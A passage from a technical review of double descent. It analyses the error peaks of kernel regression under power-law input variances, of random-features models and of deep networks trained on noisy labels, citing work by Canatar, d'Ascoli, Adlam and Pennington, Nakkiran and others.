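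Canatar and colleagues attribute the departure to the finite width of the network. They argue that at large n the network has too few parameters for the sample, and that variation from its random starting weights begins to add to the error. The first claim is doubtful, because such a network has 50,000 × 26 = 1.3 million weights and would need over a million examples to become underparameterised.

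The second half is more convincing on its own. Atanasov and colleagues describe earlier work, by two of them and others, in which finite width slows the fall in error long before n reaches the number of parameters, and sometimes before n reaches the width. That work attributed the effect entirely to variation between random initialisations. The kernel formula averages only over training sets and omits this variation, so it can describe a real network only while the variation is small compared with the error the formula predicts.

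## Kernel regression when input directions are unequal

The kernel peaks near d, d²/2 and d³/6 examples came from inputs that vary equally in every direction, which real inputs rarely do. In images, a few directions carry much of the variance, and the variance in the rest falls off roughly as a power law. Correlations between words in text follow a similar pattern. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro work out how this unequal variance affects the learning curve.

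The d input coordinates are independent Gaussians, and the j-th has variance j⁻ᵃ/r, where r = 1 + 2⁻ᵃ + … + d⁻ᵃ makes the variances add up to one. At a = 0 all the variances are equal, and a larger a makes them decline more steeply with j. The kernel is a polynomial in t, the dot product of two inputs. The numbers below use 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6 + t⁴/24, with no ridge penalty unless stated.

### Effective dimension

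The divisor r also equals the total variance divided by the largest variance, so it measures the effective dimension, or how many directions matter. For d = 100 it is 100 at a = 0, 18.6 at a = 0.5, 6.4 at a = 0.9 and 1.6 at a = 2. If a is below 1, r grows like d¹⁻ᵃ/(1 − a) as d grows, so the problem stays high-dimensional. If a is above 1, r approaches a fixed number, so adding more input directions hardly changes the problem.

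Unequal variances also spread out the mode strengths within each group. The strength of a mode is roughly proportional to the product of the variances of the inputs it involves, so x₁x₂ is much stronger than x₉₉x₁₀₀. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) showed that the gaps between the groups close one after another as a grows. The gap between the linear and quadratic groups remains only if a is below 1/2, and the gap between the quadratic and cubic groups only if a is below 1/3. At d = 100 and a = 0.8, the strongest quadratic mode, the square of the first input, has strength 0.015, while the weakest linear mode has strength 0.003. The kernel therefore learns this quadratic mode before 87 of the 100 linear modes.

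### Decay exponents below 1: lower peaks

For a below 1, Rizzi and colleagues find that the variance still peaks when n is of order d, d², d³ and so on. A few strong modes are learned before the rest of their group, but most modes involve only ordinary inputs. When d = 100, for example, 4,095 of the 5,050 quadratic modes use only inputs 11 to 100, and at a = 0.5 their strengths differ by at most a factor of about nine.

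The peaks get lower, however, because fewer modes reach the threshold together. With 100 examples and no ridge penalty, if the kernel has fully learned 100 modes and nothing else, γ from the kernel formula is 1 and the noise multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is infinite. If it has instead half learned 200 modes, γ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1. Unequal strengths leave many modes half learned at every sample size.

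For very large d, the formula gives a maximum noise multiplier in the quadratic stage of 0.42 for a = 0, 0.32 for a = 0.5 and 0.07 for a = 0.9. The unlearned part of the target is amplified by 1/(1 − γ), so peaks that come from the target also shrink as a increases.

The dips between the peaks also become shallower. At n = d^1.5, halfway between two stages, the multiplier falls with dimension as d^−0.5 if a is at most 1/2, but only as d^−0.125 if a = 0.8. With a = 0.8, the dimension must grow 256-fold to halve the multiplier.

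These results are limits, and they may be inaccurate at realistic dimensions. At a = 0.9 and d = 100, the limiting expression for r gives 15.8, but the true value is 6.4. Solving the equations directly for d = 100 and a = 0.5 shows a milder effect, in which the multiplier's linear peak falls from about 0.29 to 0.28, its quadratic peak falls from 0.45 to 0.42, and the dip between them rises from 0.19 to 0.23. Rizzi and colleagues checked the variance formula by fitting pure noise, and their simulated curves for a = 0.3 moved towards the theoretical curve as d grew.

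### Targets that follow the strong directions

Rizzi and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed, so the variance here is the part of the error due to label noise. Only the bias depends on the target, and with unequal input directions it can fall at quite different sample sizes from those where the variance peaks.

The target has a coefficient proportional to (i₁i₂…iₘ)^−ω on the degree-m mode that involves inputs i₁ to iₘ. If ω is above 1/2, the sum of the squared coefficients stays bounded as the number of inputs grows, so most of the target lies in a few strong directions. The kernel can then learn the degree-m part from about d^(m(1−a)) examples instead of dᵐ. If ω is below 1/2, the target is spread over so many weak directions that the kernel still needs about dᵐ examples.

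With a = 0.25 and d = 100, the quadratic part of an aligned target becomes learnable at about d^1.5 = 1,000 examples. The resulting drop in bias falls between the variance peaks, which lie at sample sizes of order 100 and 10,000. When the input directions are equal, the kernel has to learn all the quadratic modes at once, so bias drops at the same sample sizes where label noise raises the variance.

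At a = 0.5 the rule gives 100 examples for the quadratic part, which is also where the linear modes peak, compared with 10,000 for equal inputs. The rule leaves out constant factors, which matter at this size. If the target depends only on the square of the strongest input, with variance 1, and the label noise has variance 0.2, the kernel equations show that the average fit has learned half of the target after about 315 examples at a = 0.5 and about 4,800 for equal inputs.

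| n | Error, equal inputs | Error, a = 0.5 | Part due to label noise, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 1.24 | 0.37 | 0.054 |
| 1,290 | 0.89 | 0.076 | 0.049 |
| 8,500 | 0.22 | 0.085 | 0.084 |

With unequal input directions, the error is almost at its lowest by 1,290 examples and is slightly higher at 8,500. The rise comes entirely from label noise, which the kernel fits with the remaining quadratic modes.

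The benefit depends on which input the target uses. Wortsman and Loureiro simulated 100 inputs with a ridge penalty of 0.01 and a cubic polynomial of a single input as the target. When the target used the strongest input, the error at a = 0.9 approached zero over a range of sample sizes where the error for equal inputs stalled. When the target used the weakest input, unequal variances brought no improvement.

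Their conclusion that unequal variances can only help is right about how the required sample grows with d, but not about its actual size. At a = 0.5, the weakest of 100 inputs has a variance of 0.0054, about half of what it would be if all the variances were equal. Learning half of a target that depends on the square of this input takes about 10,700 examples, more than twice as many as with equal variances.

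### Decay exponents above 1: no peaks

If a is above 1, the k-th strongest mode has strength of about k⁻ᵃ, apart from slowly varying factors. Wortsman and Loureiro proved this for kernels that are a single power of the dot product. The variance stops depending on the sample size because a power law has no special scale. With strengths 1/k², ten times as many examples let the kernel learn ten times as many modes, but the proportion of half-learned modes near the cut-off stays the same. So γ stays at 1 − 1/a and the noise multiplier at a − 1.

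The same constant appeared in linear regression with smoothly declining variances, but there it held only while n was far below d, because a linear model has only d inputs. A kernel also has quadratic and higher modes, which continue the sequence after the linear ones, so there is no peak at n = d.

Even when the curve is flat, label noise adds error that more data never averages away. At a = 3, noise of variance σ² adds 2σ² to the error at every sample size.

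A fixed ridge penalty reduces the variance by limiting how many modes the kernel can learn. With strengths 1/k², a penalty of λ = 1 and n = 10,000 examples, the kernel learns only about 100 modes, so it has about 100 examples for each, and the noise multiplier is 0.008 instead of 1. With strengths k^(−a), the variance falls as n^(−1+1/a), so for a = 2 it halves each time the sample size quadruples.

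The penalty also slows learning. To learn the quadratic part of a spread-out target, the kernel needs about d^(2a) examples with the penalty, but only somewhat more than d² without it. For d = 100 and a = 2, that is about 100 million examples instead of somewhat more than 10,000. For a target with ω = 1 and a = 2, the bias falls as 1/√n with the penalty instead of 1/n.

The flat variance without a penalty is less well supported than the other results. For a above 1, Rizzi and colleagues justify the error formula only when λ stays above a positive constant, since the smoothing from the remaining modes vanishes as n grows. A polynomial kernel also has a finite number of modes. With degree 2 and 100 inputs, it has 5,151, counting the constant. At n = 5,151 with λ = 0, no weaker modes are left to smooth the fit, so label noise causes an infinite peak whatever the value of a. The theory avoids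 this by assuming a degree high enough that n never reaches the number of modes.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

The noisy-label curves that Canatar and colleagues measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had only one peak each, due wholly to variance.

They also found an example of an aligned target in image data. Using the NTK of a two-layer network, they compared telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s. The mode strengths were nearly the same for both pairs of digits, but the error on 0s and 1s fell faster because more of that target lay in the strongest modes.

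A smooth spectrum with a small fixed ridge would produce one peak. With strengths of 1/k² again, but now with λ = 0.01, the noise multiplier is 0.37 at n = 1, 0.83 at n = 10, 0.61 at n = 100 and 0.24 at n = 1,000. These values form one broad hump, and no group of modes reaches a threshold along it. The multiplier falls once the penalty outweighs the smoothing from the unlearned modes. If the image kernels behave this way, the position of their peak depends on the ridge penalty and not on the number of pixels. Canatar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

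The image curves are nevertheless poor evidence that unequal variances remove the later peaks, because the datasets are too small to show those peaks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives more than 300,000 quadratic modes, but the dataset has only 70,000 images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives about 4.7 million quadratic modes, but the dataset has only 60,000 images. Even if all pixels varied equally and independently, only the linear peak could appear.

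### How far the theory carries over

Theory for Gaussian inputs may still be useful for images, even though images are not Gaussian. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) treat the modes of any rotation-invariant kernel as the polynomials that would be correct for Gaussian inputs, and compute each mode's strength from the variances and covariances of the data. The resulting modes and strengths were accurate for several combinations of kernel and dataset, and the paper uses them to predict learning curves.

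Their proofs cover Gaussian data in the limit of a wide kernel, but the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used a very narrow one. Its width was 0.1, so two images whose pixels differ by 0.1 in mean square had a similarity of only 0.007. A low-degree polynomial approximates such a kernel badly, so the theory of Rizzi and colleagues has little direct bearing on it.

Kernel regression on ordinary images therefore seems unlikely to show many peaks, mainly because they would require too many examples and, when d is large, also because the variances are uneven. Many peaks are more plausible when d is small enough for the examples to outnumber the quadratic modes and the inputs have been rescaled to roughly equal variance. With 50 such inputs, the quadratic peak would come at about 1,300 examples. Data whose variances fall into widely separated blocks are another exception, since the power-law results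 assume that the variances decline smoothly.

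## Random features and small neural networks: two peaks as the sample grows

Kernel regression describes a network of unlimited width. A network of finite width has a further threshold, because it can fit only a limited number of examples exactly. As the number of training examples n grows, the network's test error can therefore peak twice, first when n reaches the input dimension d and again when n reaches the number of parameters p. d'Ascoli and colleagues call these the linear peak and the nonlinear peak. In their experiments, the linear peak comes from label noise alone, while the nonlinear peak also appears with clean labels.

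### The random-features model

The simplest model with both peaks is a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. The first layer takes the dot product of the input x with each of p random weight vectors θ, which stay fixed, and applies an activation function φ to each result. The output is

f(x) = a₁φ(θ₁·x/√d) + … + a_pφ(θ_p·x/√d)

The p values φ(θᵢ·x/√d) are the random features, and ridge regression finds the coefficients a. This is linear regression on computed inputs. Unlike in the earlier cases, adding features enlarges the model without changing the data or the target, so p and d can vary independently. As p goes to infinity, the model becomes kernel regression.

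D'Ascoli and colleagues assume that the input coordinates are independent Gaussians and that the target is a linear function of the input with variance 1. As before, σ² is 1/SNR.

### A linear part plus noise

Each dot product z = θ·x/√d behaves like a standard Gaussian variable. Any activation function of z splits into a multiple of z and a remainder that is uncorrelated with z. For the rectifier (ReLU), the split is z/2 + |z|/2.

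The degree of linearity, r, is the mean square of the activation function's linear part divided by the mean square of the whole function. (In the kernel sections r had other meanings.) For ReLU, the linear part z/2 has mean square 1/4 and the whole function has mean square 1/2, so r = 0.5. The absolute value has no linear part, so its r is 0. For tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero, r is about 0.92, and for a linear activation it is 1. The ReLU value of 0.5 includes the function's average in the mean square of the whole function. A model learns that constant from a handful of examples, so the value without it, about 0.73, is more useful for predicting the error.

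d'Ascoli and colleagues then replace the remainder with random noise, drawn afresh for every feature and every example. This seems drastic, since the remainder is a fixed function of the input. It works because two random weight vectors, like two random inputs, are nearly perpendicular in many dimensions. At d = 100, the correlation between the remainders |z| of their two features is only of the order of 0.01. A model whose n and p are comparable to d has too little data and too few features to detect such weak relations. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the exact test error in this regime and found that a model with Gaussian features of this kind has the same error.

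Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied the Gaussian replacement in models where n and p are comparable to d². It gives the wrong error if the target depends on only a few directions of the input and either the training or the test loss is not squared error. In their experiments, it still gave the right error for regression with squared error, the case considered here.

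### Why one peak is infinite and the other is not

A peak occurs when the feature table, with one row per example and one column per feature, has very small nonzero singular values. Consider d = 100 and p = 1,000. With a linear activation, the table's rank can't exceed 100, because every feature is a combination of the same 100 inputs. The table reaches that rank at n = 100, where its smallest singular value is close to zero and the error peaks as it does in linear regression. With the absolute value as the activation, the table behaves like 1,000 independent random inputs. If the features have variance 1, its nonzero eigenvalues (squared singular values divided by n) lie between about 4.7 and 17.3 at n = 100. The smallest gets close to zero only around n = 1,000.

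Ordinary activation functions have both a linear part and a remainder. At n = 100 the linear part has small singular values but the remainder does not, and adding the remainder raises the small singular values of the combined table. The remainder therefore acts like a ridge penalty. At n = 1,000 the remainder has small singular values of its own and nothing raises them, so without an explicit penalty the error goes to infinity.

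For n well below p, the effective ridge in the linear stage is 1/r − 1, measured in units of the linear part's strength. Putting this into the kernel formula for the largest noise multiplier gives

largest multiplier near n = d: ½(1/√(1 − r) − 1)

This is about 0.46 for ReLU (r = 0.73), 1.3 for tanh and 4.5 at r = 0.99. It becomes infinite at r = 1, which fits d'Ascoli and colleagues' observation that the curves change smoothly with r except close to 1, where they change abruptly.

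Their calculated spectra show the same thing. Once n exceeds d, the eigenvalues split into a linear group of d large values and a group of p − d smaller ones. The lower edge of the linear group comes closest to zero at n = d, but the smallest eigenvalue overall has no minimum there. The sum of squares of the fitted coefficients a peaks at n = p and has no peak at n = d, where the size of the linear function that the whole network computes does peak. So near n = d the model fits noise with a linear function that is too steep, and near n = p it does so with very large coefficients on the nonlinear remainders.

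### Maps of the error

d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the test error for tanh features over a grid of model sizes and sample sizes, with a ridge penalty of 0.1. At SNR = 2 (σ² = 0.5) the map has a single line of high error, along n = p. At SNR = 0.2 (σ² = 5) a second line appears along n = d.

The linear peak is easy to miss because the second line runs parallel to the model-size axis. Collecting more data for a fixed model crosses both lines, but enlarging the model on fixed data crosses only n = p. In a sweep over r, the curve against model size had one peak for every activation except the linear one, for which the error fell steadily. The curve against sample size had two peaks only when the noise was strong and r was above about 0.8.

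The kernel formula shows why the noise has to be strong. With no penalty and a very large p, a tanh model has a linear peak only if σ² is above about 0.51. In the scaling that d'Ascoli and colleagues use, a penalty λ adds λn/d to each example's similarity with itself. At n = d, their penalty of 0.1 adds 0.1, compared with about 0.03 from the remainder of tanh. This raises the noise needed for a linear peak to about σ² = 1.2, or an SNR of about 0.85. The noise is well below that level at an SNR of 2 and far above it at an SNR of 0.2.

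The two peaks are separate only if p is also much larger than d. For ReLU without a penalty at p = 10d, the noise multiplier rises from 0.55 at n = d to 0.67 at n = 2d and keeps rising up to the threshold, so the linear peak merges into the nonlinear one. At p = 100d, it peaks at about 0.48 near n = 1.4d and falls to 0.21 at n = 10d before rising again. d'Ascoli and colleagues also found both peaks for ReLU in their calculations at p = 100d.

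### Where the error comes from

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derived expressions for each source of error in the limit of large n, p and d. Without a ridge penalty, the total error for a linear target simplifies to

(L² + σ²q)/(1 − q) + (L + σ²) · n/(p − n) when n < p

L + (L + σ²) · p/(n − p) when n > p

Here L is the share of the target that the average fit has not learned. It solves sL = (1 − L)(1/r − 1 + L), where s is the smaller of n/d and p/d, and q = (1 − L)²/s. The first fraction is the error of kernel regression, which has unlimited features. The second term is the extra error from having only p features.

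The table applies this to tanh features (r = 0.92) with p = 10d and σ² = 5. "Wide" labels the noise that even an infinitely wide model would fit, and "finite" labels the noise that the model fits only because p is finite.

| n | Bias and sampling variance | Initialisation variance | Label noise, wide | Label noise, finite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5d | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
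| d | 0.15 | 0.03 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 3d | 0.002 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 8d | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 20 | 20.7 |
| 9.5d | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 95 | 95.8 |

Sampling variance comes from the choice of training inputs, and initialisation variance comes from the choice of random features. Label noise produces the entire linear peak. With clean labels, only the first two columns of numbers remain, and their sum falls from 0.54 at n = 0.5d to 0.02 at n = 3d with no peak at n = d.

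The nonlinear peak comes from the label noise σ² and a second term L, both multiplied by n/(p − n). L is the part of a linear target that p random features can't express. Any combination of ReLU features that adds up to the right linear function also includes a sum of |z| terms, which more features can shrink by averaging but not remove. At n = p = 10d, L is about 0.01 for tanh and 0.04 for ReLU. For the absolute value it is 1, because those features can't represent any part of a linear target when n and p are comparable to d.

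The clean-label peak is another case of effective noise. Mei and Montanari used ReLU features with n = 3d, no label noise and almost no ridge penalty, and found that the error rose sharply at p = n. Simulations averaged over 20 runs agreed closely with the theory. The formula gives L as about 0.14 at that threshold, so the model amplifies its own misfit as if 14% of the target's variance were label noise.

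At an SNR of 0.2, the tanh model above performs poorly at nearly every sample size. It first does better than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1, at about n = 60d, six times its number of parameters.

### Disagreement about the cause

Researchers agree on the total error but attribute the nonlinear peak to different sources. Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise, so with clean labels they count the entire peak as bias. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, also average over the random features and the training inputs. They find that the bias is finite at n = p and stays constant as p grows further, and that the peak consists entirely of noise variance and initialisation variance.

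Adlam and Pennington object that this answer depends on the order of averaging. The diverging variance seems to come from initialisation if one averages over the features first, and from sampling if one averages over the training sets first. Their method splits the variance into a part for each source alone and a part for each combination of sources, and is the only symmetric way of doing so that adds up consistently. Only two of these parts are infinite, and both are interactions. One is between the features and the training inputs and needs no label noise. The other is between the features, the training inputs and the label noise. They conclude that label noise makes the nonlinear peak worse but doesn't cause it.

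The symmetric split seems the better description because it correctly predicts that averaging over either the features or the training data is enough to remove the peak. In the table, "initialisation variance" has its looser meaning, which includes the interaction with the inputs.

### Ridge penalties and averaging

Averaging the predictions of K models that share a training set but have different random features divides the initialisation variance and the "finite" noise by K and leaves the other columns unchanged. Averaging ten models reduces the error in the table from 95.8 to about 10 at n = 9.5d, but only from 7.0 to 6.5 at n = d. As K grows, the averaged prediction approaches that of kernel regression, just as a single model's does when p grows. D'Ascoli and colleagues likewise calculated, for ReLU at p = 100d, that averaging ten models lowers the nonlinear peak and leaves the linear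 peak in place.

Lowering the linear peak takes fresh training data. If ten tanh models each had their own features and their own training set of n = d examples, averaging them would divide all of the variance by ten and bring the error down to about 0.76. Training a single ridgeless model on the pooled data would instead give a very large error, because the pooled set would have 10d = p examples, which is exactly where the nonlinear peak occurs.

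Averaging also has advantages over enlarging a single model. Doubling p moves the threshold to a larger n, and d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues found that averaging two smaller models gives a lower error over a range of sample sizes near the new threshold. It also takes less computation, since ridge regression needs steeply more as p grows. At n = d and an SNR of 10, averaging an unlimited number of models with almost no penalty gave a lower error than a single model with the best penalty at every size they plotted.

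A ridge penalty also affects one peak much more than the other. For ReLU features at p = 100d, d'Ascoli and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.00001 to 0.001, which suppressed the nonlinear peak and barely changed the linear one. The difference comes from the size of the penalty relative to the smoothing already present. At n = d, the larger penalty adds 0.001 to a smoothing of about 0.09 from the remainder, which changes the noise multiplier by about 1%. At n = p, the model has no other smoothing, and the penalty adds 0.1 because it scales with n/d. The multiplier there falls from about 4.3 to 0.2.

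Ridge regression can remove the linear peak, although d'Ascoli and colleagues come close to saying it can't. Their penalties were too small for such noisy labels. For ReLU with σ² = 5 and n = d, the best penalty is about 1.2, more than a thousand times larger than 0.001. In the limit of large p, it cuts the error from about 2.5 to 0.85. With the best penalty at every sample size, the linear peak disappears, as it does for any kernel within a single learning stage.

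The penalty also affects how activation functions compare. In simulations with d = 100, p = 1,000, an SNR of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.001, more nonlinear activations had a weaker linear peak and a stronger nonlinear one. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the stronger nonlinear peak to a larger initialisation variance. That can't be the main reason at this noise level, because L adds at most 1 to a noise variance of 5. The ridge penalty probably explains more of it. At n = p the penalty amounts to 0.01, which is about a third of the strength of the remainder for tanh, a ninth for ReLU and less than a thirtieth for the absolute value. It therefore smooths the nonlinear peak of tanh far more than those of the other two.

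### A network with three trained layers

d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real network, in which gradient descent trains all the weights. The inputs were 196 independent Gaussians. A second, untrained ReLU network with three layers of weights and 100 units per layer supplied the correct answers, and the researchers added noise with an SNR of 0.2. The trained network also had three layers of weights, with tanh activations. Each run lasted 1,000 passes over the full training set, and the researchers averaged ten runs for every combination of model size and sample size.

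The map of test error looked like that for random features, with high error near n = d (the linear peak) and again near n = p (the nonlinear peak). Replacing tanh with ReLU made the linear peak much weaker. Averaging ten networks, or adding a weight decay (a ridge-type penalty) of 0.05, reduced the nonlinear peak much more than the linear one.

The noise in this experiment may be stronger than the stated SNR suggests. That SNR is one over the noise variance, which is the true ratio only if the correct answers have variance 1. An untrained network with standard starting weights usually has much smaller outputs, so unless the researchers rescaled them, the noise variance was far more than five times the signal variance. The experiment is good evidence that a trained network can fit noise in these two ways, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens at ordinary noise levels.

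The linear peak also appeared early in training and stayed, while the nonlinear peak appeared only late. As in linear regression, gradient descent is slowest along directions with small singular values. Only the nonlinear peak depends on the smallest singular values, because at the linear peak the remainder has already raised them. Stopping early should therefore reduce the nonlinear peak more than the linear one.

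### Images

The uneven variances of real images can create extra peaks below n = d in linear regression, but they had little effect on random features regression. d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels and still found peaks at n = d and n = p. The only clear change was that a gap no longer separated the linear and nonlinear groups of eigenvalues.

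On CIFAR-10, at an SNR of 0.2, the trained network had a broad region of high error below n = d instead of a clean linear peak. With tanh, two peaks stood out within this region late in training, at about 0.03d and 0.01d. With ReLU, the nonlinear peak was strong enough to hide them. d'Ascoli and colleagues interpreted the two peaks as linear peaks caused by the uneven variances of the images. If the inputs had 196 values, as in their other network experiments, these peaks fall at about six and two training examples, which is too few to draw much of a conclusion about the structure of images.

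The nonlinear peak moved to larger samples as training went on, because a network that trains for longer can fit more examples. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that the sample size at the peak grew more slowly than p, which they attribute to real images being easier to memorise than random data. That explanation fits their other observation, that the peak lies slightly above n = p, but not the slower growth. If each new example were easier to fit than the last, the number of examples a network can fit should grow faster than p.

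d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues tested the initialisation part of the theory on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer network. They reduced each image to its ten strongest principal components and asked for a yes-or-no answer. They also scaled the network's output by a factor that keeps the weights close to their starting values. With a factor of 100, the error of a single network peaked at about 30 units per layer and then fell, while the average of 20 networks was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as random-features theory predicts. With a factor of 10, which lets the weights move more, the averaged error dipped near the threshold and then rose. So the theory holds for networks whose features barely change and begins to fail as they learn features of their own.

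### More peaks at larger sample sizes

The linear peak is the first of the kernel peaks, which can recur near d²/2, d³/6 and so on. A random-features model with enough features should also have these later peaks. In *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) proved formulas for the error when n and p are of the order of any powers of d, with inputs on a sphere. While n is much smaller than p, the model has the same error as kernel regression, including any finite peaks. The infinite peak is at n = p, and beyond it the error levels off at the error due to whatever p features can't express.

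With d = 100 and p = 100,000, the possible peaks are therefore near n = 100, near n = 5,000 and at n = 100,000. The cubic peak would come at about 170,000 examples, beyond the model's capacity, so it doesn't appear. Hu and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the error is roughly the larger of two errors, the error with n examples and unlimited features and the error with p features and unlimited examples. This rule leaves out the peak at n = p.

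### Two peaks as the model grows

Random features have only one peak as the model grows, since the linear peak depends only on n and d. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, found two peaks by letting both layers contribute to the fit. They used kernel regression with the NTK of a two-layer network. This kernel has one feature (a gradient) per weight, so with w hidden units the first layer has dw features and the second has w.

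Each block of features has its own threshold. The first layer's block can fit all the labels once dw reaches n, when the network has about n parameters in total. The second layer's block can do so only once w reaches n. The network then has about nd parameters, which is of the order of n² if d is comparable to n. In one experiment with n = 24,000 and d = 3,000, the first threshold was at 8 hidden units, or about 24,000 parameters, and the second was at 24,000 hidden units, or about 72 million parameters.

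The second peak is the nonlinear peak of random features, since the second layer's gradients are the random features φ(θᵢ·x/√d). It is only a bump because, at that width, the first layer has far more features than examples and acts as a ridge penalty on the second. For ReLU, when the second layer's starting weights have variance 1/8, this penalty adds about 0.03 to each example's similarity with itself, which is a third of the strength of the second layer's remainder. When Adlam and Pennington reduced the starting variance, the first layer contributed less and the bump grew into a spike.

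Three experiments confirmed the picture, each with a sharp peak near p = n and a bump near w = n:

| n | d | Label noise variance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 3,000 | 0 | Kernel regression |
| 24,000 | 6,000 | 4 | Kernel regression |
| 6,000 | 750 | 0 | Kernel regression and trained networks |

Two of the three experiments had no added label noise, so their peaks don't depend on it. In the noisy experiment, which also used an unusual activation function, the error was lowest at a size between the two peaks instead of at unlimited width. In the third experiment, the trained networks differed visibly from kernel regression at small widths, where the gradients change during training, and matched it more closely as the width grew.

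An untrained network also has random outputs, which training corrects only where it has data. In the first experiment, subtracting these starting outputs markedly changed the error, and Adlam and Pennington suggest that they may often dominate the error of very wide networks. Some of the error that seems to come from width there comes from the starting weights, and it can be removed without changing the kernel.

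In the terms of d'Ascoli and colleagues, both of these peaks are nonlinear, one for each block of weights, whereas a linear and a nonlinear peak come from the linear and nonlinear parts of a single activation function. Peaks from blocks of strong and weak inputs are all linear. The NTK can also have a linear peak. When Adlam and Pennington fixed the network and increased n, bumps appeared near n = d and n = w, but only at a low SNR. With clean labels, the error fell roughly as 1/n², without visible bumps.

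## Deep networks trained on wrong labels

Most of the models so far were simple enough that a formula gives their error. Deep networks that learn their own features have no such formula, so the evidence comes from experiments that flip some of the training labels.

In the best-known of these experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after changing 15% of the training labels to a random wrong class. They scaled the width of all the layers together, up to that of the standard network, and trained each version for 4,000 epochs (passes over the training set). As the width grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came at the width where a network could only just fit the training labels, including the wrong ones.

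With 20% wrong labels, the test error of a wide ResNet had the same shape over training time. It fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every label, and fell again. A medium-sized network, which only just fitted the data by the end, had a U-shaped error curve and did best if training stopped early. A small network never fitted the data, and its error fell throughout training.

To cover both cases with one rule, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error close to zero (they use a cut-off of 0.1). Widening the network or training it for longer increases this number, and they expect test error to peak when it is close to n, the number of training examples. Wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones, so they lower the effective complexity and move the peak to wider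 networks. Data augmentation also moves the peak to wider networks, and so does a larger training set, because it increases n. As a result, more data sometimes doesn't help. A five-layer convolutional network trained with 10% wrong labels had a range of widths at which four times as many examples did not improve the test error.

The rule is informal. It says where a peak may occur, but near the threshold it allows the error to go either way.

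### The same networks with correct labels

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNets' error levelled off near the threshold. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, described the peak without added noise as "smaller and easy to miss".

In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using 1,000 MNIST images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. They tried 22 widths between 1 and 5,000 hidden units, with four random starts at each width. With correct labels, test error never rose as the networks got wider. With 20% label noise and no other change, it followed a double-descent curve.

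The same kind of network did show double descent on clean labels when trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images of the same size. Jeffares and colleagues measured how sensitive these networks were to their training labels. They approximated each prediction as a weighted sum of the labels, with weights s₁ to sₙ, by treating every small training step as linear. Their measure is n times the average of s₁² + … + sₙ² over the test images. Past the threshold, it fell as the network grew.

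Dividing this measure by n would give the noise multiplier of the earlier sections if the gradients of a trained network did not depend somewhat on the labels. A network near the threshold can therefore be very sensitive to its labels whether or not they contain errors. But telling 3s from 5s is so easy that, with clean labels, there is probably little for this sensitivity to amplify.

### The final ascent

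Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that wrong labels can make a larger network worse even beyond the threshold, contrary to what double descent suggests. In many of their experiments, the test loss rose again at the largest widths, so a network of intermediate size did best. They call this rise the final ascent. On some curves it follows a double descent, and on others the whole curve is U-shaped. The final ascent is an extra rise and not another interior peak, since the loss did not come down again.

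The explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which is the random-features model of the previous section with a linear activation. The target has variance 1, and n is much larger than d, so the network can't fit every label. The important quantity is the noise per example, ν = σ²d/n.

In this limit, the error is an average over input directions. Suppose the random first layer multiplies the variance along some direction by g. The fit then learns a fraction g/(g + λ) of the target along that direction and picks up the same fraction of the noise, so

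error = average of (λ² + νg²)/(g + λ)²

where λ is the ridge penalty times d/n. The term with λ² is the unlearned target and the term with ν is the noise. The average of g is p/d, so it grows with the width while λ stays the same. Widening the network gradually cancels the penalty, and the noise term rises towards ν. The next table shows the error for ν = 0.5, which corresponds, for example, to σ² = 5 with ten examples per input.

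| Width p/d | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 0.1 | Error, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Without a penalty, the error stays flat once p exceeds d. With a penalty, it falls to a minimum at an intermediate width and then rises back to the unpenalised value of ν. The lowest error any penalty can reach is ν/(1 + ν), so the final ascent can raise the error by a factor of at most 1 + ν. This is an increase of at most 50% here, and 5% with ten times as many examples.

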